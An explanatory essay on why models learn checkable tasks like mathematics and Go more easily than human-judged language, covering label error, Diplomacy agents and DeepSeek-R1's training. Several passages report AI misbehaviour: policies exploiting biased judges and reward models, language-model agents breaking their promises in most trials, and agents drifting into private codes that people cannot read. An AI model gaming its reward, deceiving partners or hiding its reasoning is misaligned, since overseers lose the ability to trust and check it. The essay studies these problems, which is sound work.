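# Why machines learn checkable tasks more easily than human language, and what unreliable human judgements do to training

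## Feedback, ground truth and human judgement

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses billions of adjustable numbers to calculate, from the text so far, a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Assistants such as ChatGPT write their replies by picking one token after another in this way. Training means adjusting the numbers, and developers need feedback on which outputs are better than others to do it. The quality of this feedback varies enormously between tasks. In arithmetic, and often in programming, a computer can check whether an answer is right. For most writing and conversation, developers rely on people's judgements of the output, and people disagree, get tired and sometimes believe a mistake because it is stated confidently.

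Suppose a developer wants an assistant to get better at adding 4,816 and 2,977 and at writing a condolence letter to a user's colleague whose father has died. The developer collects a thousand attempts at each task. A few lines of code can score all the sums in under a second by comparing each answer with 7,793 and giving it a 1 if it matches and a 0 if it doesn't. Here 7,793 is the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or real outcome, independent of what any judge thinks of an attempt.

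The same program can check the spelling, the length and the father's name in each letter, but a letter that passes can still hurt the person who opens it. So the developer hires readers. At two minutes a letter, one reader needs more than thirty-three hours to score a thousand letters, and a second reader will score some of them differently. Each recorded judgement, or label, is evidence of a letter's quality, but it may be wrong.

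### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Models learn mainly in two ways. One is imitation, in which the training program adjusts the model so that, at each position in a text somebody wrote, the token the writer chose becomes more probable. Language models first train this way on an enormous amount of existing text, but this does not yet make them assistants. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, gives the example of a freshly trained model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Developers then train the model on demonstrations, which pair requests with good answers.

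Imitation needs no scorer because the example itself supplies the feedback, token by token, and there is plenty of prose to learn from. But imitation gives no signal for surpassing the examples. Training aims to match the model's probabilities to the habits of the people it copies, so a letter counts as a deviation whether it is better or worse than the demonstration. Verma ran into a related problem with a model that was meant to use a search engine. It had learned from thousands of expert examples, many with a second search after a poor first one. On a real question, it searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

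In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes models that copy human reasoning as "inherently capped" by their examples. Silver and Sutton argue slightly more cautiously in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation alone has not produced superhuman ability in many important fields, and probably cannot. "Capped" may be too strong, since a model that has learned from millions of writers can combine things that no single writer knew. It is safer to say that nothing in imitation training pushes the model to surpass those writers.

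Reinforcement learning supplies that push. The model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, makes its own attempts. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, the reward, and the update makes the better-scored attempts more likely and the others less so. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to output y after request x, and r(x, y) for the reward. The two methods then have different goals:

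- Imitation maximises the average of log π(y | x) over pairs (x, y) that people wrote.
- Reinforcement learning maximises the average of r(x, y) over outputs y that the policy itself produces.

If four of sixteen attempts at a sum are right, the update favours whatever those four did. If all sixteen are wrong, they get the same score and the update has nothing to favour, so developers usually train a model by imitation first and use reinforcement learning afterwards. Reinforcement learning does not always add new abilities. In Verma's own measurements, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose by about two percentage points, while the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Training had mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. Those runs used small models on at most eight graphics processors, so they are weak evidence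 about training at the scale of the large companies.

The main difficulty in training depends on where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic checker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from people's judgements, usually through a reward model, which is a second model that predicts which outputs people would prefer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, the main problem with a checker is finding any of the rare successful attempts, while the main problem with people is that their feedback is noisy and varied.

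### What makes a task easy to verify

In practice, developers get the strongest results by training a reward model on human choices and then using reinforcement learning to train the policy against it. This is a little surprising, because the reward model cannot contain more information than those choices, so a developer might expect to do at least as well by fitting the policy to them directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examined several explanations and found most support for the idea that, on some tasks, judging outputs well is simpler to learn than producing good ones. The reward model learns the simpler skill from the data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among the policies that the reward model rates highly.

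In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) bases a general claim on the same gap between solving and checking. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Not every task is so easy to check, but a developer can often make checking easier by preparing material in advance, such as an answer key for a mathematics problem or tests for a program. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: everybody agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check ranks solutions by how good they are.

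In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, asks instead whether a model can practise the task. He says practice requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start afresh), efficient (the model can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process scores each attempt). The table lists Wei's five properties first, then Karpathy's three.

| Condition | The sum | The letter |
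|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Complete | Partial: a wrong name is bad, the right tone is open |
| Fast check | Under a second | Minutes for an opinion, months for the effect |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Only with many readers |
| Verdict close to real quality | Yes | Loosely |
| Ranking by degree | No, right or wrong | Yes, but readers rank differently |
| Resettable | Yes | The text is, the bereaved reader is not |
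| Efficient | Yes | Writing is cheap, judging is not |
| Rewardable | Yes | Only for surface features |

The sum misses one of the eight, but Wei points out that a developer can fix this by averaging many right-or-wrong results into a graded score. The letter's gaps are harder to fix. Even the reset fails, because a developer can replace the text but nobody can receive the first letter after a death twice.

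Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. "Law" is a strong word for the evidence in the essay, which is mostly that the field's popular benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. Benchmark builders select tasks that are easy to verify. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks, tells them to reject anything with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". *benchmarking real work*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that tests of long software projects contain too few tasks with unclear goals or results that are hard to check. A record that consists of checkable tasks can show that AI gets good at those tasks, but not that it does worse at others.

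The history of particular systems, from game players to chatbots, is a better test. The law would be less credible if training made quick gains on a task that nobody could check well, or stalled on a solvable task with an easy and accurate check. It also needs a qualification, because assistants already write fluent letters of condolence through imitation, which Karpathy counts among the "weaker means" left for unverifiable tasks. So the law is most interesting as a claim about how far a model can get beyond its examples. It leaves open what happens when a check is sometimes wrong, as is normal with human judges.

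### Why some tasks are hard to verify

A task can be hard to verify for several reasons. Sometimes a check exists but takes too much work. Wei points out that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) adds the example of translation, where properly verifying a paragraph means translating it again. More money and better tools help in these cases.

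For some tasks, the outcome is known only much later. Wei's example is a new diet, which takes a sentence to propose and years to test. Letters of condolence are another example. *Bereavement interventions to support informal caregivers in the intensive care unit* (Moss, Wollny and colleagues, 2021) reviews a trial in 22 French intensive care units. After a patient's death, 123 relatives received a handwritten letter and 119 did not. Each letter had to acknowledge the death, name the patient, mention a personal impression, address the relative's own part, offer help and express sympathy. A program could check most of that list. After one month the letters had made no measurable difference, but after six months the relatives who had received one showed more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress than the others. A single trial of one kind of letter hardly proves that condolences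 do harm. Still, detecting the effect took six months and a comparison group, and neither the checklist nor an ordinary reader's opinion would have revealed it.

Other tasks, such as writing a poem, have no agreed right answer. Writers classify these tasks in incompatible ways. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) divides all tasks into verifiable ones, with a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable ones, with subjective criteria. The diet does not clearly fit either group. In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) lists "whether a joke is funny" with sudoku among the things that are easy to verify. He is right for a single reader, who knows within seconds whether she laughed. But a developer has to give each of a thousand jokes a single score that holds for readers in general.

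Silver and Sutton distinguish between two kinds of human feedback. An expert who reads a cake recipe and declares it good is prejudging it, while a person who eats the cake and says it was tasty is reporting a consequence. Only the eater's report depends on how the cake turned out. A system that learns from the expert cannot discover a better recipe if the expert fails to appreciate it.

Language has all of these problems, often within one text. It is easy to check whether the letter gives the right date for the funeral, but checking whether its anecdote about the father is true may take several telephone calls. Whether it comforted anybody becomes clear later, if at all, and how warm or restrained it should have been depends on the reader. Some language does have an outcome that can be checked quickly. For example, someone who has just read an explanation of compound interest can be tested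 on a new example. But developers have mostly settled for prejudgement, because a rater can give it immediately.

### How human judgements go wrong

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) borrows a model from psychology and survey research that treats a label as a measurement with error. On an underlying scale, the label reflects the true value plus three errors: β for the difficulty of the item, ρ for the judge's lasting tendencies, and σ for chance variation at the time of judging. For training, whether an error depends on some feature of the output matters as much as the source of the error.

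Random error is error that, among outputs of the same true quality, does not depend on which output is being judged. Chew and colleagues give the example of a judge who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true in one session and, when tired or distracted, as false in another. Collecting more labels and taking the majority reduces this error. If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three judges is right about 78 per cent of the time, and the majority of eleven about 92 per cent.

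Systematic error is tied to a feature of the output, such as its length or format. For example, a judge who mistakes length for care may prefer a padded letter to a better short one. If all eleven judges share this bias, a majority vote won't correct it. Worse, the policy can learn to pad its letters. A systematic error is exploitable if it leads judges to accept bad outputs and a policy can learn to trigger it. Machine judges are also prone to systematic errors. When DeepSeek used one of its earlier models to choose between pairs of replies, it queried the model four times per pair and randomized the order so that position would not decide the result. It also kept the preferred and rejected replies comparable in length.

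A label is dishonest if the person who gave it does not believe it or did not do the work of judging. A worker paid a fixed sum per comparison, for example, might click on the left-hand letter every time without reading either. The model of Chew and colleagues has no separate term for dishonesty and represents a careless worker only as someone with a high error rate. But the remedy depends on the motive. Shuffling the order turns the lazy worker's clicks into something like random error, while someone with a stake in a product will keep voting for it in any order.

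Finally, judges may differ without anybody being wrong. One person may find "You're being ridiculous" offensive both times they are asked, while another finds it harmless both times. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes these real differences from errors by the reason behind the label. An error has an invalid reason, such as a misread instruction, but when the difference is real, more than one label is valid.

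Chew and colleagues looked for this difference in 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, and had explained why. Two months later the same four reviewed the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of a wrong label when the consensus was the standard. But people were somewhat less likely to take back their own label in the later review if the pair was ambiguous. The researchers identified the ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves, so neither figure is an independent measurement. Still, people stood by many of the labels that looked wrong when compared with the consensus.

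The same seems to hold when people compare assistants' replies. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two collections of such comparisons, in which judges disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

The French relatives differed as well. *It Was the Only Thing I Could Hold Onto, But…* (2017) drew on 52 interviews with people who had received the hospital's letter and on 26 letters that recipients wrote back. Their responses included feelings of support and closure, but also doubt, ambivalence and, for some, a return of the trauma. Extra labels would not settle which of these readers was right about the letter. A developer who reduces their reactions to one reward has to favour some readers over others, unless the policy can learn to write differently for each.

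## Go and Diplomacy: two games with a score, one of them played by talking

The rules of the board game Go settle who won, whereas two readers can disagree about a letter without either being wrong. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go therefore shows what training can achieve when the labels contain almost no error. Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers on the eve of the First World War, also ends with an unambiguous score, but its players negotiate with each other during the game. This makes it a good test of how much training on such a score can achieve when a system has to talk to people.

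### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games

AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. It had first learned to imitate the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned from no human games. One reason for this approach, according to the company's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), was that human knowledge may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable".

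AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, a function with a large set θ of adjustable numbers. From a position on the board, the network calculates a probability pₐ for each possible move a and a value v that predicts the result, where +1 is a win for the player whose turn it is and −1 a loss. Training repeats four steps:

1. **Search.** The program looks ahead from the current position in 1,600 simulations. Each one follows the moves with the best average value so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates as likely but the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the way.
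2. **Move.** The search gives each move a probability πₐ, which is higher the more often the simulations visited that move. The program picks its move from these probabilities, after about 0.4 seconds of thinking.
3. **Result.** When the game is over, the program applies the rules and labels every position with z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. **Learning.** An update changes θ so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The improved network then guides the search in later games.

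The update reduces this loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

If the network gave the eventual winner a value of only 0.2, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term trains the network to imitate its own search, which usually finds stronger moves than the network's first guess. The third term keeps the numbers in θ small, so that the network does not simply memorise its games.

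AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0 in a match. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master was a program that had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

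Each label z took only computing time to produce, was available as soon as the game ended, and was right about who had won. Human scoring conventions give no clear result if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so the researchers trained the program with stricter rules that can score any final position. To save time, the program also resigned games that looked lost. The researchers had it play a tenth of its games to the end anyway, to measure how often the resigning side could still have won, and kept that share below 5 per cent.

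A game's correct result is only rough evidence about any single position in it, because a player can be winning at move 50 and blunder at move 200. Over millions of games, such accidents largely average out, as random errors do. Errors that training could exploit would have been worse, but z contained practically none, because the way to get more +1s in Go is to win.

This allowed AlphaGo Zero to depart from human play without penalty. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training. In an interview that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) reprint in *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver recalls that the program rediscovered the standard corner sequences people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some with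 its own, which professionals now study.

### Why self-play was not enough in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players, who may break any promise they make. Then all players reveal their orders at once. A unit can support the move of another unit, including another player's, and winning is almost impossible without support from other players.

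If nobody reaches 18 centres, a common scoring rule divides the square of each player's centre count by the sum of all players' squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66, 23 and 11 per cent. A program can calculate this as easily as a result in Go. Seven equally good players would average about 14.3 per cent each.

Self-play has a mathematical guarantee in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Given enough computing power, suitable methods converge on a strategy that, in a balanced game, does not lose on average against any opponent. The program doesn't need to know how people play. This guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate. Suppose two allies want to capture a province. They succeed if either one attacks and the other supports, but fail if both attack or both support. Neither ally gains by changing a working arrangement alone, so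 self-play can settle on either one. Both score the same, so the score doesn't show which one other people use.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested self-play on a version of Diplomacy without conversation, in which players signal only through their moves. Like AlphaGo Zero, its agent, DORA, learned without human games. In a two-player variant, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78 per cent after a correction for luck. For the full game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot, in the table, is an earlier program that learned from human games.

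| One agent | Its six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Equal strength | | 14.3% |

DORA scored 22.8 per cent among six copies of DipNet, an older imitator of human play. It also did far better among SearchBots than SearchBot did among DORAs, so it was not simply a weak player. The two runs of DORA used the same method, rules and score but differed in their random starting point, and each did badly among copies of the other. The most likely explanation is that they had settled on different conventions.

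A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, entered DORA in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. It came 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. The winner was another of their agents, Diplodocus, which also learned through self-play but paid a penalty for straying from human habits. During planning it maximises

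u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where u(π) is the expected score of policy π, τ is a policy that imitates human players, and D measures how far π diverges from τ. A large λ keeps the agent close to human play, and a small one lets it chase the score. Diplodocus assumes that the other players may be of either kind, and chooses its own moves with a small λ.

The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 per cent, against 13 per cent for DORA. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. However, three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. Agents without the penalty moved further from human play as training went on. A similar departure in Go had given professionals new ideas to study, but in Diplomacy it left the agents with partners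 who did not share their habits.

Bakhtin and colleagues call language the clearest example of the problem. A self-play agent that could send free-form messages but had no human data "would almost certainly not converge to using English".

### CICERO learned its moves from the score and its sentences from people

Later in 2022, Meta presented CICERO, an agent that plays the full game, including the conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how it combines a planner that chooses moves with a dialogue model that turns the plan into messages. The planner learned through self-play with the kind of penalty used for Diplodocus. The dialogue model learned first from internet text and then from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games.

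To connect the two, the researchers labelled each human message with an intent, meaning the moves that the sender and recipient would make if the conversation stopped there. They couldn't use the moves that followed, because players lie and change their minds. So they trained a separate model on cases where a lie detector had judged the players truthful, and used it to infer the moves each message implied. On a small test set, the labels matched the message's content 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler method.

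CICERO predicts what every player will do from the board and the conversation so far. It then chooses its own best move and a plausible move for its partner, and passes both to the dialogue model as the intent. For example, if it plans to take Bulgaria with Austria's help, it can ask Austria for support. It plans again after each message it sends or receives.

Experts rated messages in 126 situations. Without the board or an intent, the dialogue model wrote messages that were consistent with the board 62 per cent of the time and with the plan 76 per cent of the time. With both, the figures rose to 87 and 93 per cent. That still left many faulty messages, so CICERO passed each one through several filters:

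- Sixteen classifiers, which had learned to tell human messages from deliberately damaged or machine-written ones, caught 83 per cent of nonsense in a test.
- A check for messages that contradicted the plan caught 65 per cent of them and removed 24 per cent of all messages.
- A third filter estimated how each message would change the other players' moves, and blocked those that would hurt CICERO, such as telling a neighbour about a coming attack. Experts preferred the messages it let through to the ones it blocked 62 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50.

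These filters are much less accurate than the scoring of the game. A program can count supply centres without error, but the researchers had to hire experts even to find out how often messages made sense.

CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, more than double its opponents' 12.4 per cent, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. It also occasionally contradicted its own plans. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players overlooked these mistakes because negotiation rounds lasted only five minutes and people make similar ones.

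Self-play shaped CICERO's moves, but its dialogue model learned by imitating people, not from the score. Simulating conversations during self-play would have taken an enormous amount of computation, and agents in earlier experiments of that kind had completed their tasks in language nobody could interpret.

### How much the talking contributed

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, asked whether CICERO won through its words or its moves. They ran 180 games in which seven copies of CICERO played each other and only three could send messages. In some games the three sent their normal messages, in others only the parts about moves, and in others random messages from old games. Compared with random messages, the best form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing as France instead of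 Russia added 2.8.

Copies of the same program already share their habits, so they may have little to gain from talking. Among people, a player who sent random messages would probably not keep allies for long. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore also ran two dozen games between CICERO and people. The human players wrote down their planned moves before each negotiation. A program extracted the promises from the messages. The researchers counted a commitment as broken when a player promised a move and didn't make it, and counted a player as persuaded when they followed a suggestion that wasn't in their original plan.

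CICERO won nearly every game, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was a program. These players had been told to guess who was a program. In the original league, where players had no reason to look for one, nobody detected CICERO during a game. It was less deceptive partly by design, because the planner gave the dialogue model the moves that CICERO actually planned to make that turn. It could still break a promise later if its plan changed.

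General-purpose language models have since played Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), larger models did better on average, although 6 to 14 per cent of their orders were faulty. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation. With negotiation, the lead shrank to 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports that OpenAI's older o1 also did worse when it had to negotiate, and suggests that the volume of messages overwhelmed it. Alternatively, promises to allies may hold a strong player back. Newer models have replaced all of these, and none of them had trained on the game's score, so the results are little evidence of what such training would do.

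To study the conversations themselves, researchers have returned to using judges. *SPIN-Bench* used a language model to annotate 1,864 messages, and *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) used one to classify the tactics of people and models. The final score is a poor substitute for such judgements, even for telling whether the players were honest. *When Agents Lie* (2026) had language models announce their moves in several simpler games and then choose what to do. In one of them, Diners, groups of Llama agents broke their word in 98.4 per cent of trials and earned 2.99 points on average, while groups of GPT agents did so in 96.7 per cent of trials and earned 2.00. The points alone could not have shown that both lied almost constantly.

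### When a private code earns the same reward

Developers could still try to train the words directly by rewarding agents when their communication succeeds. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) did this with a guessing game in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. A speaker and a listener see the same two cartoon pictures, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker sends a message, the listener picks a picture, and both receive +1 if the choice is right and −1 if it is wrong. This reward is as easy to check as the result of a Go game.

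The researchers trained several speakers, each together with its own artificial listener, and then tested them with people. These are the shares of correct choices on pairs of similar pictures, where guessing gives 0.50:

| How the speaker learned | With its own listener | With people |
|---|---|---|
| From the reward alone | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| From human captions alone | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| From captions, then from the reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
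| From captions, with the reward used only to choose among them | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The speaker that learned from the reward alone invented a code that worked almost perfectly with its partner but was useless to people. The third speaker is more worrying for developers of assistants, because it started with English. Further training on the reward made it more successful with its partner but harder for people to understand, and it produced messages such as "it is camping camping". Researchers call this language drift, which *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes as the gradual loss of a language's grammar and meaning in agents that train only to complete a task.

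The reward cannot prevent this because many different codes earn the same reward. If the speaker swaps "tree" and "ground" in every message and the listener swaps them back, the listener still picks the same pictures. One of the speakers in the experiment did use "tree" for the ground. The first speaker had 100 symbols, so there are 100! ways to assign their meanings, a number with 158 digits, and all of them score equally well. "Ground" means ground because English speakers use it that way, but the reward depends only on which picture the listener picks.

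Agents can also develop a private code while using correct English. In another test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so each message was fluent and true. When the training also adjusted how both agents processed the pictures, success with the artificial listener rose from 0.88 to 0.96, while success with people fell from 0.92 to 0.88. For one pair of pictures, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both, so a person could only guess, but the artificial listener picked the right one. The agents had apparently come to use the sentence to signal some other difference between the pictures.

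All the remedies reintroduce human usage. The last speaker in the table kept its caption model unchanged and used the reward only to select one of twenty captions. Lazaridou and colleagues also tried a listener that had learned from human captions and was then fixed, so it could not adapt to the speaker. The best speakers trained with it again reached 0.86 to 0.87 with people. Lu and colleagues repeatedly train a copy of the agent on the task for a while, then have the original imitate the copy's output.

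Drift of this kind may also affect current language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, any reasoning that leads to the right answer earns the same reward. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that such a reward sets no limit on how far the reasoning can drift from human language, whereas imitating a fixed set of examples does. They link this to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning mixed English and Chinese.

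The proof shows only that drift can happen, so Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on school mathematics, five times with each method. They measured how readable the reasoning was by having other models guess the answer from part of it. For two of the three, reinforcement learning produced less readable reasoning than imitation did. Models from runs that differed only in random seed also had more trouble following each other's reasoning, much as the two runs of DORA had failed to cooperate. The third model, Qwen, could already solve many of the problems and hardly drifted. The researchers take this as a sign that drift arises when a model has to find new ways of reasoning, though they used only one set of problems and no human readers.

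## DeepSeek-R1: learning mathematics and code from automatic checks

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model whose reasoning came to mix English and Chinese, learned from a reward almost as reliable as the result of a Go game. DeepSeek presented it in January 2025 together with a more polished model, DeepSeek-R1, and published the work in *Nature* that September. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to continue text from 14.8 trillion tokens and had no training as an assistant. DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero by RLVR alone, without first having it imitate worked solutions.

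The "Zero" recalls AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, but this model had already learned from text containing a great deal of mathematics and code. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, some of the web pages in that text also contained answers that OpenAI's models had written.

### How GRPO learns from right and wrong answers

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts. A short template specified one pair of markers for the reasoning and another for the answer. A program checked mathematics attempts by comparing the final answer with a key, and competitive programming attempts by compiling the code and running it on test cases. An attempt could earn an accuracy reward for being right and an equally weighted format reward for using the markers, but the content of the reasoning was not scored.

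DeepSeek updated the model with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, all in the right format, and two of them are correct. The accuracy rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Correct attempts get a larger advantage when they are rarer. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65.

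If all the attempts at a question are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Very hard questions are therefore nearly useless. If the model solves a question once in a hundred tries, all 16 attempts will fail about 85 per cent of the time. R1-Zero could make progress because its base model already got some answers right.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward is still to come at each point in the text, much as AlphaGo Zero predicts the winner from a position. That network is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO avoids training it by using the group's average reward instead. But GRPO gives the whole attempt a single advantage, so a pointless detour on the way to a right answer becomes more likely along with the useful steps. Similarly, in AlphaGo Zero's training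 data, the position after a blunder is labelled as winning if the player who blundered still won the game.

GRPO also limits how far the model can move. It maximises the average, over the attempts, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here ρᵢ is the attempt's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so raising a good attempt's probability by more than a factor of 1 + ε doesn't increase the objective any further. The last term penalises distance from a reference policy. Diplodocus, the Diplomacy agent, had a similar penalty for departing from human play. But DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, to only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the model's drift, but it didn't keep the model's writing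 close to the way people write.

### What R1-Zero gained

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. The total of about 5.3 million attempts is slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. During training, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the share to 86.7 per cent, well above the average for human competitors.

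The attempts also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. DeepSeek had not rewarded length or self-checking. Presumably attempts with these features were right more often, so the update favoured them.

These results do not show how much of the ability was new. Verma's small experiments suggested that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and a higher score at the first attempt is consistent with that. DeepSeek also writes that models have "substantial potential" for reasoning before this training. Still, going from about one problem in six to more than three in four is a large practical gain, and it required an answer key but no human judge.

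DeepSeek chose not to train a reward model to score the reasoning or the answers for these tasks. It had observed that policies learn to exploit such models during long training, and retraining the reward model would have taken more computation and complicated the process. Answer keys and test suites contain errors too, but a policy can't change which number an answer key accepts by wording its response differently.

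### Making the reasoning readable

R1-Zero was a poor assistant because its reasoning was hard to read and it did badly at writing and open-ended questions. It also mixed languages, which the reward did not penalize. DeepSeek suspects the mixing occurred because the model's training text was mostly Chinese and English.

A checker can even change a model's style without ever examining it. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, describe RLVR as a filter. In their simplified model, the share of a style s after training is proportional to

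(share before training) × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ(s)]

where μ(s) is the probability of a right answer in that style and β is the strength of the penalty for change. Take two equally common styles, one right 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. With a very small β, the first becomes twice as common as the second. If mixing languages made R1-Zero even slightly more accurate, training would have favoured it for that reason.

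To make R1 readable, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning:

1. The model imitated thousands of curated examples with conversational, readable reasoning.
2. It practised on checkable tasks, with an additional reward for keeping to one language.
3. It imitated a larger collection that mixed reasoning with other material, such as writing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, puts the collection at about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own answers.
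4. It practised again, with checkers for reasoning tasks and reward models for general requests.

The language reward is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. If 180 of 200 words are English and the target is English, the reward is 0.9. DeepSeek found that this reward made the model slightly less accurate, as we would expect from the filter if mixing languages had helped, but kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. The reward is a very crude measure of readability, since "It is camping camping", the kind of message that drifting agents produced in the picture game, would score 1.

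The table shows scores after each of the four stages, with R1-Zero for comparison. AIME and CNMO (a Chinese olympiad) test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. The Codeforces rating measures skill in competitive programming. In AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, a language model judges replies to general requests.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
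| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

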